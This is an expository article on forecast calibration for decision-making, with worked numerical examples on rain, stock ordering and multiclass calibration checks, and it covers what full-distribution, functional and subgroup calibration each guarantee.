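# Calibration for decisions: what full-distribution, functional and subgroup calibration each guarantee

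## Forecasts, functionals and the decisions made from them

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events then happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Calibration matters mainly because people act on forecasts. A farmer uses them to decide whether to cover a crop, and a shop to decide how much stock to order. When there are more than two possible outcomes, calibration can mean many different requirements, which protect the person acting on the forecast to very different degrees. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, report finding dozens of definitions in the literature and say they gave up trying to list them all.

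### The setting

Each case has features x, such as this morning's air pressure or a patient's history, and an outcome y that nobody knows yet. A predictor f is a rule that turns the features into a forecast f(x), which may be a probability distribution over the possible outcomes or a single number that summarises one. Cases come from a fixed joint distribution of features and outcomes, and "on average" always means over that distribution. The ideal forecast would be the true distribution of the outcome given the features, but nobody observes that distribution. As Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, we see only individual outcomes drawn from it, such as whether a particular day was wet or dry. Calibration is attractive because checking it requires only forecasts and outcomes.

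The person who acts has a set of actions and a loss function ℓ(a, y), which measures how bad action a is when the outcome is y. The best response to a forecast is the action with the lowest expected loss, assuming the forecast is true. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, going without one on a wet day has a loss of 0.9, and the other two combinations have no loss. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − p) with an umbrella and 0.9p without one. These are equal at p = 0.1, so the best response is to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is 10% or more.

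Meteorologists have long used a version of this in which protection costs a fixed amount C whatever the weather, and bad weather without protection costs L. The best response is to protect when the forecast probability exceeds C/L. Wilks uses this model in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* to explain why forecasters should publish probabilities. A forecaster who announces only "rain" or "no rain" has to pick a cut-off, which suits only the users whose C/L equals it. Many other users would do better to ignore the forecast and either always protect or never protect.

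A functional, which many papers call a "property", is a rule that assigns a value to each probability distribution. Examples include the mean and the 0.8-quantile, the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability 0.8. Once the losses are fixed, the best action is also a functional. The umbrella rule, for example, assigns "carry" or "leave at home" to every distribution over rain and no rain.

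Familiar summaries of a distribution are often best responses to some loss. The mean minimises expected squared error. A shop that loses 1 on every unsold unit and 4 on every sale it misses for lack of stock should order the 0.8-quantile of demand. One more unit is worth ordering as long as four times the chance of selling it exceeds the chance of not selling it, which holds until the chance of not selling it reaches 0.8. A forecast of mean demand does not give the shop this quantile.

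### Calibration for yes-or-no outcomes

Write y = 1 for rain and y = 0 for no rain, and let f(x) be the forecast probability of rain. The predictor is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v for every value v that the predictor uses.

The part after the bar restricts the average to the cases whose forecast was v. A conditioning event is a set of cases like this, over which we compare forecasts with outcomes. What calibration guarantees depends heavily on which set we choose.

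Forecasters were stating their uncertainty before there was a theory of calibration. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, attached a weight to each of 1,951 weather predictions. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports that 98.5% of the predictions he marked "almost certain" came true, as did 93.8% of those with "normal probability" and 78.7% of the "doubtful" ones. Cooke was long considered the pioneer of explicit uncertainty in weather forecasts, until *The Early History of Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) corrected the record. Some form of the practice may go back to the late eighteenth century. According to Wilks, the US Weather Bureau made rain probabilities an official nationwide product in 1965. Its forecasters were very good at them within a few years. In the Bureau's data for 1967–68, the stated probabilities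 for the period just ahead differed from the observed frequencies by 0.03 on average.

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, judged weather forecasters reliable for temperature as well as rain. "Reliability" was then a common name for calibration, as were "realism" and "external validity". Other people were much less well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that when experimenters asked for a range that should contain an unknown quantity 98% of the time, the true value fell outside it in 20 to 50% of cases.

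In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who issues a new forecast every day using everything known so far, must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run. Dawid thought this an embarrassment for the theory of rational belief, since no amount of past miscalibration could shake the forecaster's confidence. The theorem's more lasting contribution may be that it covers any test set of days, provided that the decision to include a day comes before its outcome is known. Suppose wet days tend to follow wet days, and a forecaster quotes the running frequency of rain. The forecasts look calibrated over all days but are too low over the days that follow a wet day.

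### Calibrated and useless

Dawid also remarked that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days and the forecast is always 30%, then it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast. The same argument applies when there are more than two outcomes. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes two extremes that are both calibrated, the true distribution of outcomes given the features and the overall distribution of outcomes ignoring the features.

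A set of hypothetical forecasts from Wilks shows how much two calibrated forecasters can differ in value. The forecasts take eleven values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They are perfectly calibrated and average 30%, with 0% forecast on 29% of days and 100% on only 2%. Each day, a farmer can pay 300 to cover a crop that rain would otherwise damage by 1,000. A constant forecast of 30% would also be calibrated, but it is worth nothing to this farmer, who loses 300 a day on average whether or not the crop is covered. With the varied forecasts, the farmer leaves the crop uncovered on the 55% of days when the forecast is below 30%. Averaged over all days, rain damage on those days costs 36 a day and covering the crop on the other 45% costs 135. The total is 171, so the varied forecasts save the farmer 129 a day.

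Accuracy behaves in much the same way. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a split of the score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy had devised:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. Resolution measures how far those frequencies spread around the overall 30%. Both forecasters have zero miscalibration. The constant forecast has zero resolution and scores 0.21, while the varied forecasts have a resolution of about 0.091 and score about 0.119.

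A forecaster can also be accurate without being calibrated. Someone who forecasts 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one has a Brier score of 0.01, far better than either of the others, although it never rains on the 10% days. This miscalibration can still cost a farmer money. If covering the same crop costs 50, the farmer does so whenever the forecast is above 5%. With these forecasts, that means covering it every day and paying 50 each time, while covering it only on the 90% days would cost an average of 15 a day.

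### What the yes-or-no case hides

When an outcome has only two possible values, one probability determines the whole distribution, so a 30% chance of rain implies a 70% chance of no rain. In this case, full-distribution calibration and functional calibration are equivalent if the functional is the mean, though they are different requirements in general. Full-distribution calibration means that, among the cases that receive a given predictive distribution, outcomes follow that distribution. Functional calibration means that, among the cases that receive a given value of the functional, the functional of the outcomes' distribution equals that value. If the two outcomes are coded as 0 and 1, cases with the same predicted mean also have the same predicted distribution, so both requirements apply to the same groups of cases. Within a group, outcomes with a mean of 0.3 must be 30% ones and 70%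 zeros, so matching the predicted mean also matches the predicted distribution.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that eight definitions of calibration that differ in general become equivalent when the outcome is binary. Even then, the equivalence does not extend to every functional, because a coarse one, such as the more likely outcome, discards information about the probability. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 100% every day in a place where it rains on 70% of days correctly identifies the more likely outcome but gets the probability wrong.

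With three classes, a forecast can meet one of these requirements without meeting another. In one example from Resin and colleagues, the forecast is always 40% for class 1 and 30% each for classes 2 and 3, while the true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. Checking only the probability of the top-ranked class would reveal no error, because class 1 does occur 40% of the time. But someone who bets on class 1 wins 40% of the time, as expected, when they could have won 50% by betting on class 2.

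One might hope to escape by cutting the outcome into yes-or-no questions and calibrating each of them. Another of their examples, with outcomes that one can read as low, medium and high, rules this out:

| Share of cases | Forecast (low, medium, high) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| 20% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 20%, 70% |
| 20% | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

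The forecast for "high" is 25% in the first two rows, whose cases occur in a ratio of three to one, and "high" happens in (3 × 10% + 70%)/4 = 25% of those cases. The forecasts for "low" pass the same test. Yet in the second row, "high" happens 70% of the time. The check misses this error because it pools cases with the same forecast for "high", even when their full forecast distributions differ, which lets their errors cancel.

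The gap can be even wider for numerical outcomes. Suppose the shop forecasts a demand of exactly 100 every day, while actual demand is 50 or 150 with equal chance. The forecast's mean is calibrated, and the shop orders 100 and computes an expected loss of zero. It actually loses 125 a day on average, because it loses 50 in unsold stock on slow days and 200 in missed sales on busy ones. Ordering 150 every day would reduce the average loss to 50.

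### Two questions and two choices

The shop took the wrong action and also expected the wrong loss. These are separate failures. A decision-maker can ask whether any other rule that sees only the forecast would do better than acting on the forecast. They can also ask for accurate loss estimation, meaning that the average loss computed from the forecasts equals the average loss incurred.

Suppose it rains on only 20% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and rain on an uncovered crop costs 1,000. Three farmers who differ only in what they pay for a cover fare quite differently on those days:

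| Cost of covering | Best response to 30% | Expected loss from the forecast | Actual average loss | Lowest achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | cover | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 250 | cover | 250 | 250 | 200 |
| 400 | leave open | 300 | 200 | 200 |

The first farmer never notices the miscalibration. The second budgets correctly but takes the wrong action, and would save 50 a day by reading every 30% as 20%, a correction that Dawid says is commonly suggested. The third takes the right action but sets aside too much money. If the forecast had been calibrated, the answer to both questions would have been yes for every possible cost. The same holds for any number of outcomes and any loss function if the whole distribution is calibrated, but that is a demanding requirement for a forecaster to meet.

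A forecaster who settles for less must choose a functional and a set of conditioning events. The functional can be the whole distribution, its mean, a quantile, or the action that some user will take. The conditioning events can be all the cases with the same forecast, all the cases in which a user takes the same action, or either of these within a subgroup, such as patients with a particular medical history. A predictor that is calibrated overall can still be miscalibrated for such a subgroup. The two choices are independent, so a forecaster can calibrate a mean within many subgroups or a whole distribution over the entire population.

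Derr and colleagues give the example of an early-warning system in Wisconsin's public schools, which forecasts each pupil's chance of graduating on time. The authorities then sort pupils into high, medium and low risk. The scores do not match graduation rates, either among pupils with the same score or on average within a risk category. Pupils in the high-risk category do graduate less often than the rest, so the label is correct and may be enough for a school that only wants to know whom to help first. Whether the authorities could also work out from the scores the loss from putting pupils in the wrong category depends on the loss function, and several loss functions lead to the same three categories.

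## Calibrating the whole distribution

A forecaster who wants to satisfy every user at once needs full-distribution calibration. If q stands for a predictive distribution, the predictor f has it when

P(Y = y | f(X) = q) = q(y) for every outcome y and every distribution q that the predictor uses.

For numerical outcomes, the same equation must hold with every range of values in place of y. Tsyplakov introduced this condition in 2011 as "auto-calibration", according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011). Machine-learning papers usually call it "canonical" or "distribution" calibration. According to *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2022), someone who receives such a forecast should use it without correcting it.

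### Why it serves every decision-maker

Suppose a town council decides each winter evening whether to grit the roads. Without grit, the next day costs nothing if it is dry, 10 if it rains and 100 if it snows. Gritting costs 15 and prevents all of this damage except 10 when it snows. Tonight's forecast is 50% dry, 30% rain and 20% snow. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 23 without grit and 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 25 = 17 with it, so the council grits and sets aside 17.

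To see why it can rely on both the action and the budget, take all the cases with forecast q. A rule that sees only the forecast has to take the same action a in all of them. Its average loss over these cases is

Σ P(Y = y | f(X) = q) ℓ(a, y) = Σ q(y) ℓ(a, y), summing over the outcomes y.

The left side is the loss the decision-maker incurs, and the right side is the loss computed from the forecast. Calibration makes them equal for every action. The best response minimises the right side, so it also minimises the left. Averaging over the forecasts q extends both results to the whole population. The argument does not depend on any particular feature of ℓ, so it holds for every loss function.

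*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls these two guarantees "no regret" and "accurate loss estimation". The forecast also gives the council more than a correct average. Gritting costs 25 on exactly 20% of nights with this forecast and 15 on the rest, so a council that worries mainly about its worst nights can plan for those too.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a converse. If the losses computed from the forecasts are right for every loss function and its best response, the predictor must have full-distribution calibration, because some decision-makers have enough actions to treat every forecast differently. Suppose it snows on only 15% of the nights with the forecast above. Someone who pays 20 only on those nights for a ticket worth 100 if it snows expects to break even but loses an average of 5 per ticket.

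### Three conditions on the guarantee

The calibration has to be exact. If nights with this forecast turn out 50% dry, 40% wet and 10% snowy, gritting costs 16 on average and leaving the roads alone costs 14, but the council still grits and budgets for 17.

The mix of cases also has to stay the same. Suppose the predictor is calibrated in a town where it snows on 10% of days, and a second town, where it snows on 20%, adopts it. Dry and rainy days are proportionally rarer in the second town, but the same signs precede each kind of weather. By Bayes' rule, it snows there 20% of the time after a forecast of 60% dry, 30% rain and 10% snow. Given this forecast, the second town's council doesn't grit the roads and expects to lose 13, but it loses 22.7 on average. It would have lost 17 by gritting. Simeone suggests planning for the worst distribution within some distance of the original one, but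 the council would need to know roughly how far conditions could drift.

The last condition is that the decision-maker knows nothing relevant beyond the forecast. Suppose half of the earlier nights with a forecast of 50% dry, 30% rain and 20% snow are mild and half are freezing. The mild nights are 50% dry and 50% rain, and the freezing nights are 50% dry, 10% rain and 40% snow. The forecast is calibrated over the two kinds together. A council with a thermometer can grit only on freezing nights, which costs 12 on average instead of 17. Calculating the cost of that policy from the forecast would give 20, so side information can also make the loss estimate wrong. Zhao and colleagues exclude rules that use the features directly, and point to multicalibration as the tool for them.

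### What it costs to check

Full-distribution calibration conditions on the whole probability vector, and the number of possible vectors grows quickly with the number of outcomes. If a forecaster states probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. Checking calibration means estimating the outcome frequencies separately for the cases that received each forecast.

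How fast the number of groups grows with the number of classes, k, depends on the size of the rounding steps. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓₚ Error*, rounded each of the k probabilities down to a multiple of 1/λ and showed that this leaves at most (λ + k)!/(λ! k!) groups. For a fixed λ, this bound grows only as a power of k. But rounding errors add up over the classes, so keeping the total error small requires finer steps as k increases, and the number of groups then grows exponentially.

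Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, proved that no test can avoid estimating every group. Their argument compares two worlds in which a predictor uses a huge number of well-separated forecasts equally often. In the first, the predictor is calibrated because each outcome is a new draw from the forecast. In the second, the first time a forecast appears, its outcome is drawn from that forecast, and the same outcome follows whenever the forecast returns. The data look identical until some forecast comes up twice, so no test can tell the two worlds apart before then. With a million possible forecasts, the first repeat takes on the order of a thousand cases, as in the birthday paradox.

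The number of well-separated forecasts grows exponentially with the number of classes, k. Gopalan and colleagues showed that, when k is large enough, any calibration test that is right at least two-thirds of the time needs at least (c/α)^((k−1)/2) cases. Here c is a constant and α is the average distance the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. Adding two classes multiplies this bound by c/α.

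Bairaktari and Nguyen avoid the bound by changing how they measure the error. The usual measure takes the gap between forecast and frequency for each group and class, weights it by the group's share of cases, and adds up the results. They raise each weighted gap to a power p > 1 before adding, so many small gaps add little to the total. With this measure, they can recalibrate any given predictor with almost no loss of accuracy, using a number of cases polynomial in the number of classes. The extreme version counts only the largest weighted gap. A group with less than a share ε of the cases cannot have a weighted gap above ε, so at most 1/ε groups can exceed that level.

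This greatly weakens the guarantee for decisions. In the world of repeated outcomes, a million forecasts each account for a millionth of the cases, so no weighted gap can exceed one in a million. The predictor therefore scores almost perfectly even though every forecast is badly wrong. Zhao and colleagues make calibration easier to achieve in a different way, by limiting the number of actions a decision-maker can choose from.

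Producing calibrated forecasts is easier than checking someone else's, because forecasters can choose which distributions to use. If cases come from a fixed distribution, forecasting the overall frequencies in every round is enough. The problem becomes hard when an opponent can choose the outcomes. Until recently, every known method for this setting needed a number of rounds exponential in the number of classes d. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) gave the first method that needs only a polynomial number of rounds in d for any fixed accuracy. It also proved that the number of rounds must grow faster than any power of d if the permitted error shrinks like one over a power of d.

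*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) improved the method's bound to d^(O(1/ε)) rounds for an average error of ε, so halving the permitted error squares the bound. On each round, the forecaster stores a weighted average of past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on going back in time. It then spreads its next forecast over the stored averages, using the same weights. Because the method uses past outcomes but not the features, its forecasts can be calibrated without being very informative.

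Checking is even harder when outcomes are numerical. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature is a whole curve, and a forecaster may never issue the same curve twice, which leaves one case in each group. Statisticians have proposed several formal tests, but *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes full-distribution calibration as typically difficult to assess with diagnostic tools. Resin and colleagues call it "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" in this setting.

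### The weaker checks

In practice, the most common check for numerical outcomes is less demanding. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If demand turns out to be 70 and the forecast gave a 60% chance of 70 or less, the PIT is 0.6. When forecasts are fully calibrated, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. (For outcomes such as counts, the definition needs some added randomness.) An even spread guarantees that 80% prediction intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time, but only on average over all cases.

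That average can hide large errors. Suppose a shop has two branches. At the small branch, the forecast spreads demand evenly over 0 to 100, but actual demand is spread evenly over 0 to 50. At the large branch, the forecast spreads demand evenly over 200 to 300, but actual demand is spread evenly over 250 to 300. The PIT values fill the lower half of the scale at the small branch and the upper half at the large one, so the pooled values are spread evenly over the whole scale. If an unsold unit costs 1 and a missed sale costs 4, the shop orders 80 and 280 and expects to lose 40 a day at each branch. It loses an average of 55 a day at the small branch and 25 at the large one. The average across the branches is 40, as expected, but only because the two forecasts have the same shape. Ordering 40 and 290 would have cut that average to 20.

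PIT values can also be evenly spread even when forecasts are wrong about the events that matter most to a user, such as floods. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) therefore restricts each forecast to a chosen range and applies the PIT check only to outcomes in that range.

Marginal calibration requires the average of all the forecasts to match the overall frequencies of the outcomes. The shop's forecasts fail because they give demand between 50 and 100 an average probability of 25%, and such demand never occurs. But a forecaster with no skill can pass by picking a past day at random and forecasting its weather with certainty. Resin and colleagues point out that forecasts built from a limited number of random draws have a milder form of this flaw. Weather ensembles and generative neural networks both produce forecasts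 this way.

Threshold calibration concerns the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below a level t. For every t, among cases with the same probability, the outcome must be at or below t that often. This suits someone whose loss depends only on whether a river rises above a barrier. Their expected loss will be correct, and if they choose the action that minimizes it, no other rule based only on this probability can do better, though a rule that uses the whole forecast might. The forecasts of low, medium and high outcomes in the previous section are threshold calibrated, despite the large error in one of them.

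Two checks are common for outcomes without an order, such as the object in a photograph. Confidence calibration requires only that the most likely class occur as often as its forecast probability. Zhao and colleagues showed that it works for people who either name that class or decline to answer, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a fixed loss between 0 and 1. These people can rely on such forecasts to decide when to decline, but not whether to name a different class, as with the bet on class 1 in the previous section.

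Class-wise calibration applies the yes-or-no test to each class separately. It serves people who care about a single class, but it can fail as soon as they combine two. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know whether a picture shows an animal, when the only animals among the classes are cats and dogs. An example from Resin and colleagues, with labels added here, supplies the numbers. The four forecasts are equally common:

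| Forecast (cat, dog, car, boat) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 40%, 10%, 40%, 10% |
| 20%, 40%, 20%, 20% | 10%, 40%, 10%, 40% |
| 20%, 20%, 40%, 20% | 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% |
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 40% | 40%, 10%, 10%, 40% |

For instance, when the forecast for "cat" is 20%, the picture shows a cat in (10% + 10% + 40%)/3 = 20% of cases. The forecasts for the other classes match their frequencies in the same way. The forecasts for "cat" and "dog" add up to 60% in the top two rows and 40% in the bottom two, but the picture shows an animal half the time in every row.

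Full-distribution calibration implies all five of these checks. Resin and colleagues worked out how the checks relate to one another:

| Check | Cases pooled | What has to match | Which other checks it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | all | PIT values and an even spread | none |
| Marginal | all | average forecast and overall frequencies | none |
| Threshold | same probability of t or less | that probability and its frequency, for every t | marginal |
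| Class-wise | same probability for a class | that probability and its frequency, for every class | marginal |
| Confidence | same top probability | that probability and the top class's frequency | none |

Their counterexamples rule out every other implication among the five. When there are two possible outcomes, only the marginal and confidence checks remain weaker than full calibration.

### Passing every check and still misleading

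Since each check catches different errors, it is natural to run several. But a forecaster can pass all five and still mislead people. Resin and colleagues constructed six equally likely forecasts for three outcomes:

| Forecast for outcomes 1, 2, 3 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 10%, 60%, 30% |
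| 20%, 40%, 40% | 20%, 60%, 20% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 30%, 10%, 60% |

These forecasts also pass two stricter checks based on quantiles. One requires each forecast quantile to be correct among the cases that share it, and the other applies a PIT condition within those groups. In the hierarchy Resin and colleagues drew up for numerical outcomes, the only conditions these forecasts don't meet are full-distribution calibration and a variant of the PIT check that uses no added randomness.

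Suppose someone can bet on either outcome 2 or outcome 3, with a prize of 100 for a correct bet. After the forecast in the top row, both bets appear to be worth 20, but the bet on outcome 2 is actually worth 30 and the bet on outcome 3 is worth 10. If the prize for outcome 3 were 110, the forecast would even make the worse bet look better, because the bet on outcome 3 would appear to be worth 22 but would actually be worth 11.

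The damage remains after averaging over the six forecasts. With equal prizes, someone who picks the outcome with the higher forecast probability, and outcome 3 in a tie, expects to win 43.3 per bet on average but actually wins 38.3. Choosing outcome 2 in a tie would win 48.3, the most that any rule based only on these forecasts can achieve.

The checks miss this because errors cancel when different forecasts are pooled, as in the previous section. Three of the forecasts give outcome 2 a probability of 20%, and it actually happens 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, which averages to 20%. With three outcomes, every yes-or-no question is about either one outcome or the other two, so these forecasts give calibrated answers to all of them. But choosing between two bets requires comparing two probabilities within the same forecast, and none of the checks tests that comparison.

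Here, sorting the data by the whole forecast would expose the problem, since there are only six groups. When there are too many groups, Resin and colleagues suggest combining the marginal and confidence checks with modal calibration. Modal calibration requires the predicted most likely class to be the most common one among the cases that share that prediction. If several classes tie for the top probability, they have to be equally common. The combination would detect the problem in the six forecasts, because one of them ties outcomes 1 and 2 at 40%, yet outcome 1 is three times as common after that forecast. But Resin and colleagues list another example, from a 2019 paper by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, that passes all three checks and the class-wise one without being fully calibrated.

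## Calibrating a single functional

A shop that orders stock once a day needs a calibrated forecast of only one number, the amount to order. This is much easier to check than a forecast of the whole distribution of demand, because the shop only has to group past days by the reported number. If the reports are multiples of 10 between 0 and 200, there are 21 groups, however many levels of demand are possible.

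Let Γ stand for the functional, such as the mean or the 0.9-quantile, and let f(x) now be a reported value of it. The predictor has functional calibration if

Γ(distribution of Y given f(X) = γ) = γ for every value γ that the predictor reports.

If Γ is the mean, demand must average 100 over the days when the report is 100. If Γ is the 0.9-quantile and demand varies continuously, demand must be at or below 100 on 90% of the days when the report is 100.

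Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call this condition T-calibration and trace the general notion to work from 2020 by Arnold and by Ferro and colleagues. They write that a user can take a calibrated value "at face value". The condition can apply both to a value computed from a predictive distribution and to a single number announced without one. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, require the same condition within every group of a given collection, so functional calibration is the special case with a single group that contains everyone. According to Resin and colleagues, the two theories developed independently and at the same time.

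### Recognising the right value

A loss function is consistent for a functional if reporting the functional's true value minimises the expected loss, whatever the distribution. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. For the τ-quantile, one consistent loss is τ for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the report and 1 − τ for each unit by which it falls short. A shop that loses 9 on every missed sale and 1 on every unsold unit has ten times this loss with τ = 0.9, so it should order the 0.9-quantile of demand.

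An identification function V(γ, y) gives a more direct test, because its expected value is zero exactly when the report γ is correct. For the mean, it is γ − y, the amount by which the report was too high. For the τ-quantile, it is 1 − τ if the outcome is at or below the report and −τ if it is above. The expected value for the quantile is P(Y ≤ γ) − τ, which Noarov and Roth describe as average overcoverage.

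The identification function is generally the slope of a consistent loss, as *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) notes. In the shop's case, if demand is lower than the order with probability p, ordering one more unit changes the expected cost by p − 9(1 − p) = 10(p − 0.9). This change is zero when the order equals the 0.9-quantile of demand and positive when the order is already too large.

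With an identification function, functional calibration becomes

E[V(f(X), Y) | f(X) = γ] = 0 for every reported value γ.

This form also shows why full-distribution calibration implies functional calibration. If the whole distribution is calibrated, V averages zero over the cases that share a predictive distribution. It therefore also averages zero when we pool all the cases whose predictive distributions have the same mean, say 100. Gneiting and Resin proved this for every functional that has an identification function. Some familiar functionals, such as the variance, don't have one.

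### Right on average

Many forecasters check only that V averages zero over all cases. For the mean, this requires the average report to equal the average outcome, which statisticians call unbiasedness. For the 0.9-quantile, it requires the outcome to be at or below the report in 90% of cases. Both conditions follow from functional calibration but are much weaker. A forecaster could meet the quantile condition by reporting a million units on a random 90% of days and zero on the rest, as long as the shop sells something every day.

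A less absurd forecaster can fail in the same way. Suppose that half of all days are quiet, with demand spread evenly from 40 to 140, and the other half are busy, with demand spread evenly from 60 to 160. The shop loses 9 on each missed sale and 1 on each unsold unit, and it orders whatever the forecaster reports as the 0.9-quantile. Three forecasters would give it these results:

| Report on quiet days | Report on busy days | Demand met in full on quiet days | On busy days | Overall | Average daily cost |
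|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 160 | 80% | 100% | 90% | 50 |
| 140 | 140 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 50 |
| 130 | 150 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 45 |

All three forecasters have the right coverage on average, but the one who reports 120 and 160 doesn't have functional calibration, because demand is at most 120 on only 80% of the days with that report. The forecaster who always reports 140 is calibrated, because the report is the same every day and demand is at most 140 on 90% of days. This forecast is calibrated for the same reason as the constant 30% chance of rain, and it costs the shop 5 a day more than the calibrated forecast that separates quiet days from busy ones.

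Gneiting and Resin showed that, for means and quantiles, passing the weaker check of being right on average implies being right for each reported value if the forecast error is independent of the report. Classical regression usually assumes this independence. The error is independent of the report for the forecaster who reports 130 and 150, since demand minus the report is spread evenly from −90 to 10 on both kinds of day. It is not independent for the one who reports 120 and 160, whose errors range from −80 to 20 on quiet days and from −100 to 0 on busy ones.

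### When acting on the report is optimal

Functional calibration protects a decision-maker whose best action depends on the distribution only through the functional Γ, so that some rule a(γ) gives the best action for every distribution with Γ = γ. If the predictor is calibrated for Γ, no rule that sees only the report f(x) has a lower average loss than a(f(x)).

The proof is the same as for full-distribution calibration, except that it groups cases by the report instead of the whole forecast. Calibration means that the outcomes in cases with report γ have a distribution P with Γ(P) = γ, so a(γ) minimises the average loss over those cases.

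The argument holds even if the rest of the predictive distribution is wrong or was never specified. But the decision has to depend on the functional being calibrated, so it helps to know which decisions depend on each of the common functionals.

The mean is enough to choose the best action when the difference in loss between any two actions is linear in the outcome. Suppose the shop can rent a packing machine that costs 150 a day and saves 2 on every unit customers want. If demand is Y, renting saves a net 2Y − 150. The expected saving is 2E[Y] − 150, so the shop should rent whenever mean demand exceeds 75, however widely demand varies around that mean.

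The losses themselves can be curved, as long as the curved part is the same for every action. Squared error is an example, because the difference between reporting r and reporting s is

(r − y)² − (s − y)² = r² − s² − 2(r − s)y,

which is linear in y. Ordering stock is different. If missed sales and unsold units each cost 1, ordering 120 is 20 worse than ordering 100 when demand is below 100, and 20 better when demand is above 120. The difference is linear only between those levels, so the mean isn't enough to choose between the two orders.

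A quantile is the relevant functional when a decision has a fixed cost per unit of shortage and a fixed cost per unit of surplus. Its level is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs. The relevant quantile is the median if the costs are equal, and the 0.9-quantile if a unit of shortage costs 9 and a unit of surplus costs 1.

Quantiles also serve some yes-or-no decisions. Suppose homeowners along a river can each pay to protect their house before a possible flood, and protection costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent. They should pay if the chance of the river rising above their barrier is more than 10%, which is true exactly when the 0.9-quantile of the river's height is above the barrier. A single calibrated quantile therefore serves all these owners, however high their barriers are. An owner whose protection costs a fifth of the damage needs the 0.8-quantile instead.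 Calibrating the probability that the river will stay below one particular height serves owners with any ratio of protection cost to damage, but only if their barrier is at that height.

Calibrating more quantiles helps more decision-makers, but not all of them. The six forecasts at the end of the previous section pass a quantile check at every level, yet they mislead someone choosing between two bets.

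### The right order and the wrong budget

Suppose a forecaster predicts every day that demand will be spread evenly between 50 and 150, but it is actually spread evenly between 90 and 110. The forecast's median is 100, and so is the true median. The median is therefore calibrated although the distribution is five times too wide. Two shops with different costs use this forecast:

| Cost of a missed sale | Cost of an unsold unit | Order based on the forecast | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Best order | Cost of the best order |
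|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 25 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 140 | 45 | 40 | 108 | 9 |

The shop with equal costs needs the median, so calibrating the median guarantees that it orders the right amount. That order is on average 5 units away from actual demand, but the forecast puts the distance at 25, so the shop sets aside five times too much money. The guarantee covers only the choice of order. The cost of that order depends on how widely demand spreads around the median, and the median contains no information about the spread. To predict the loss as well, the forecaster has to calibrate something more than the median.

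The other shop needs the 0.9-quantile. The forecast puts it at 140, but demand never exceeds 110, so the shop has at least 30 unsold units every day. It pays 40 a day on average when it could have paid 9. Even ordering the median would have cost only 25. Yet its budget is nearly right, because it expected to pay 45. Comparing predicted and actual costs would therefore make the forecast look worse for the shop with equal costs, whose orders were perfect, than for this one, which pays over four times as much as necessary.

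The mean of this forecast is also calibrated, so a shop deciding whether to rent the packing machine can rely on it. The shop would rent, expecting to save 2 × 100 − 150 = 50 a day, and it would save that amount. The prediction is right here because the saving is linear in demand.

### What coarser functionals inherit

The shop with the packing machine only needs to know whether mean demand is above or below 75. The recommendation to rent or not is itself a functional, and it is coarser than the mean because the mean determines it.

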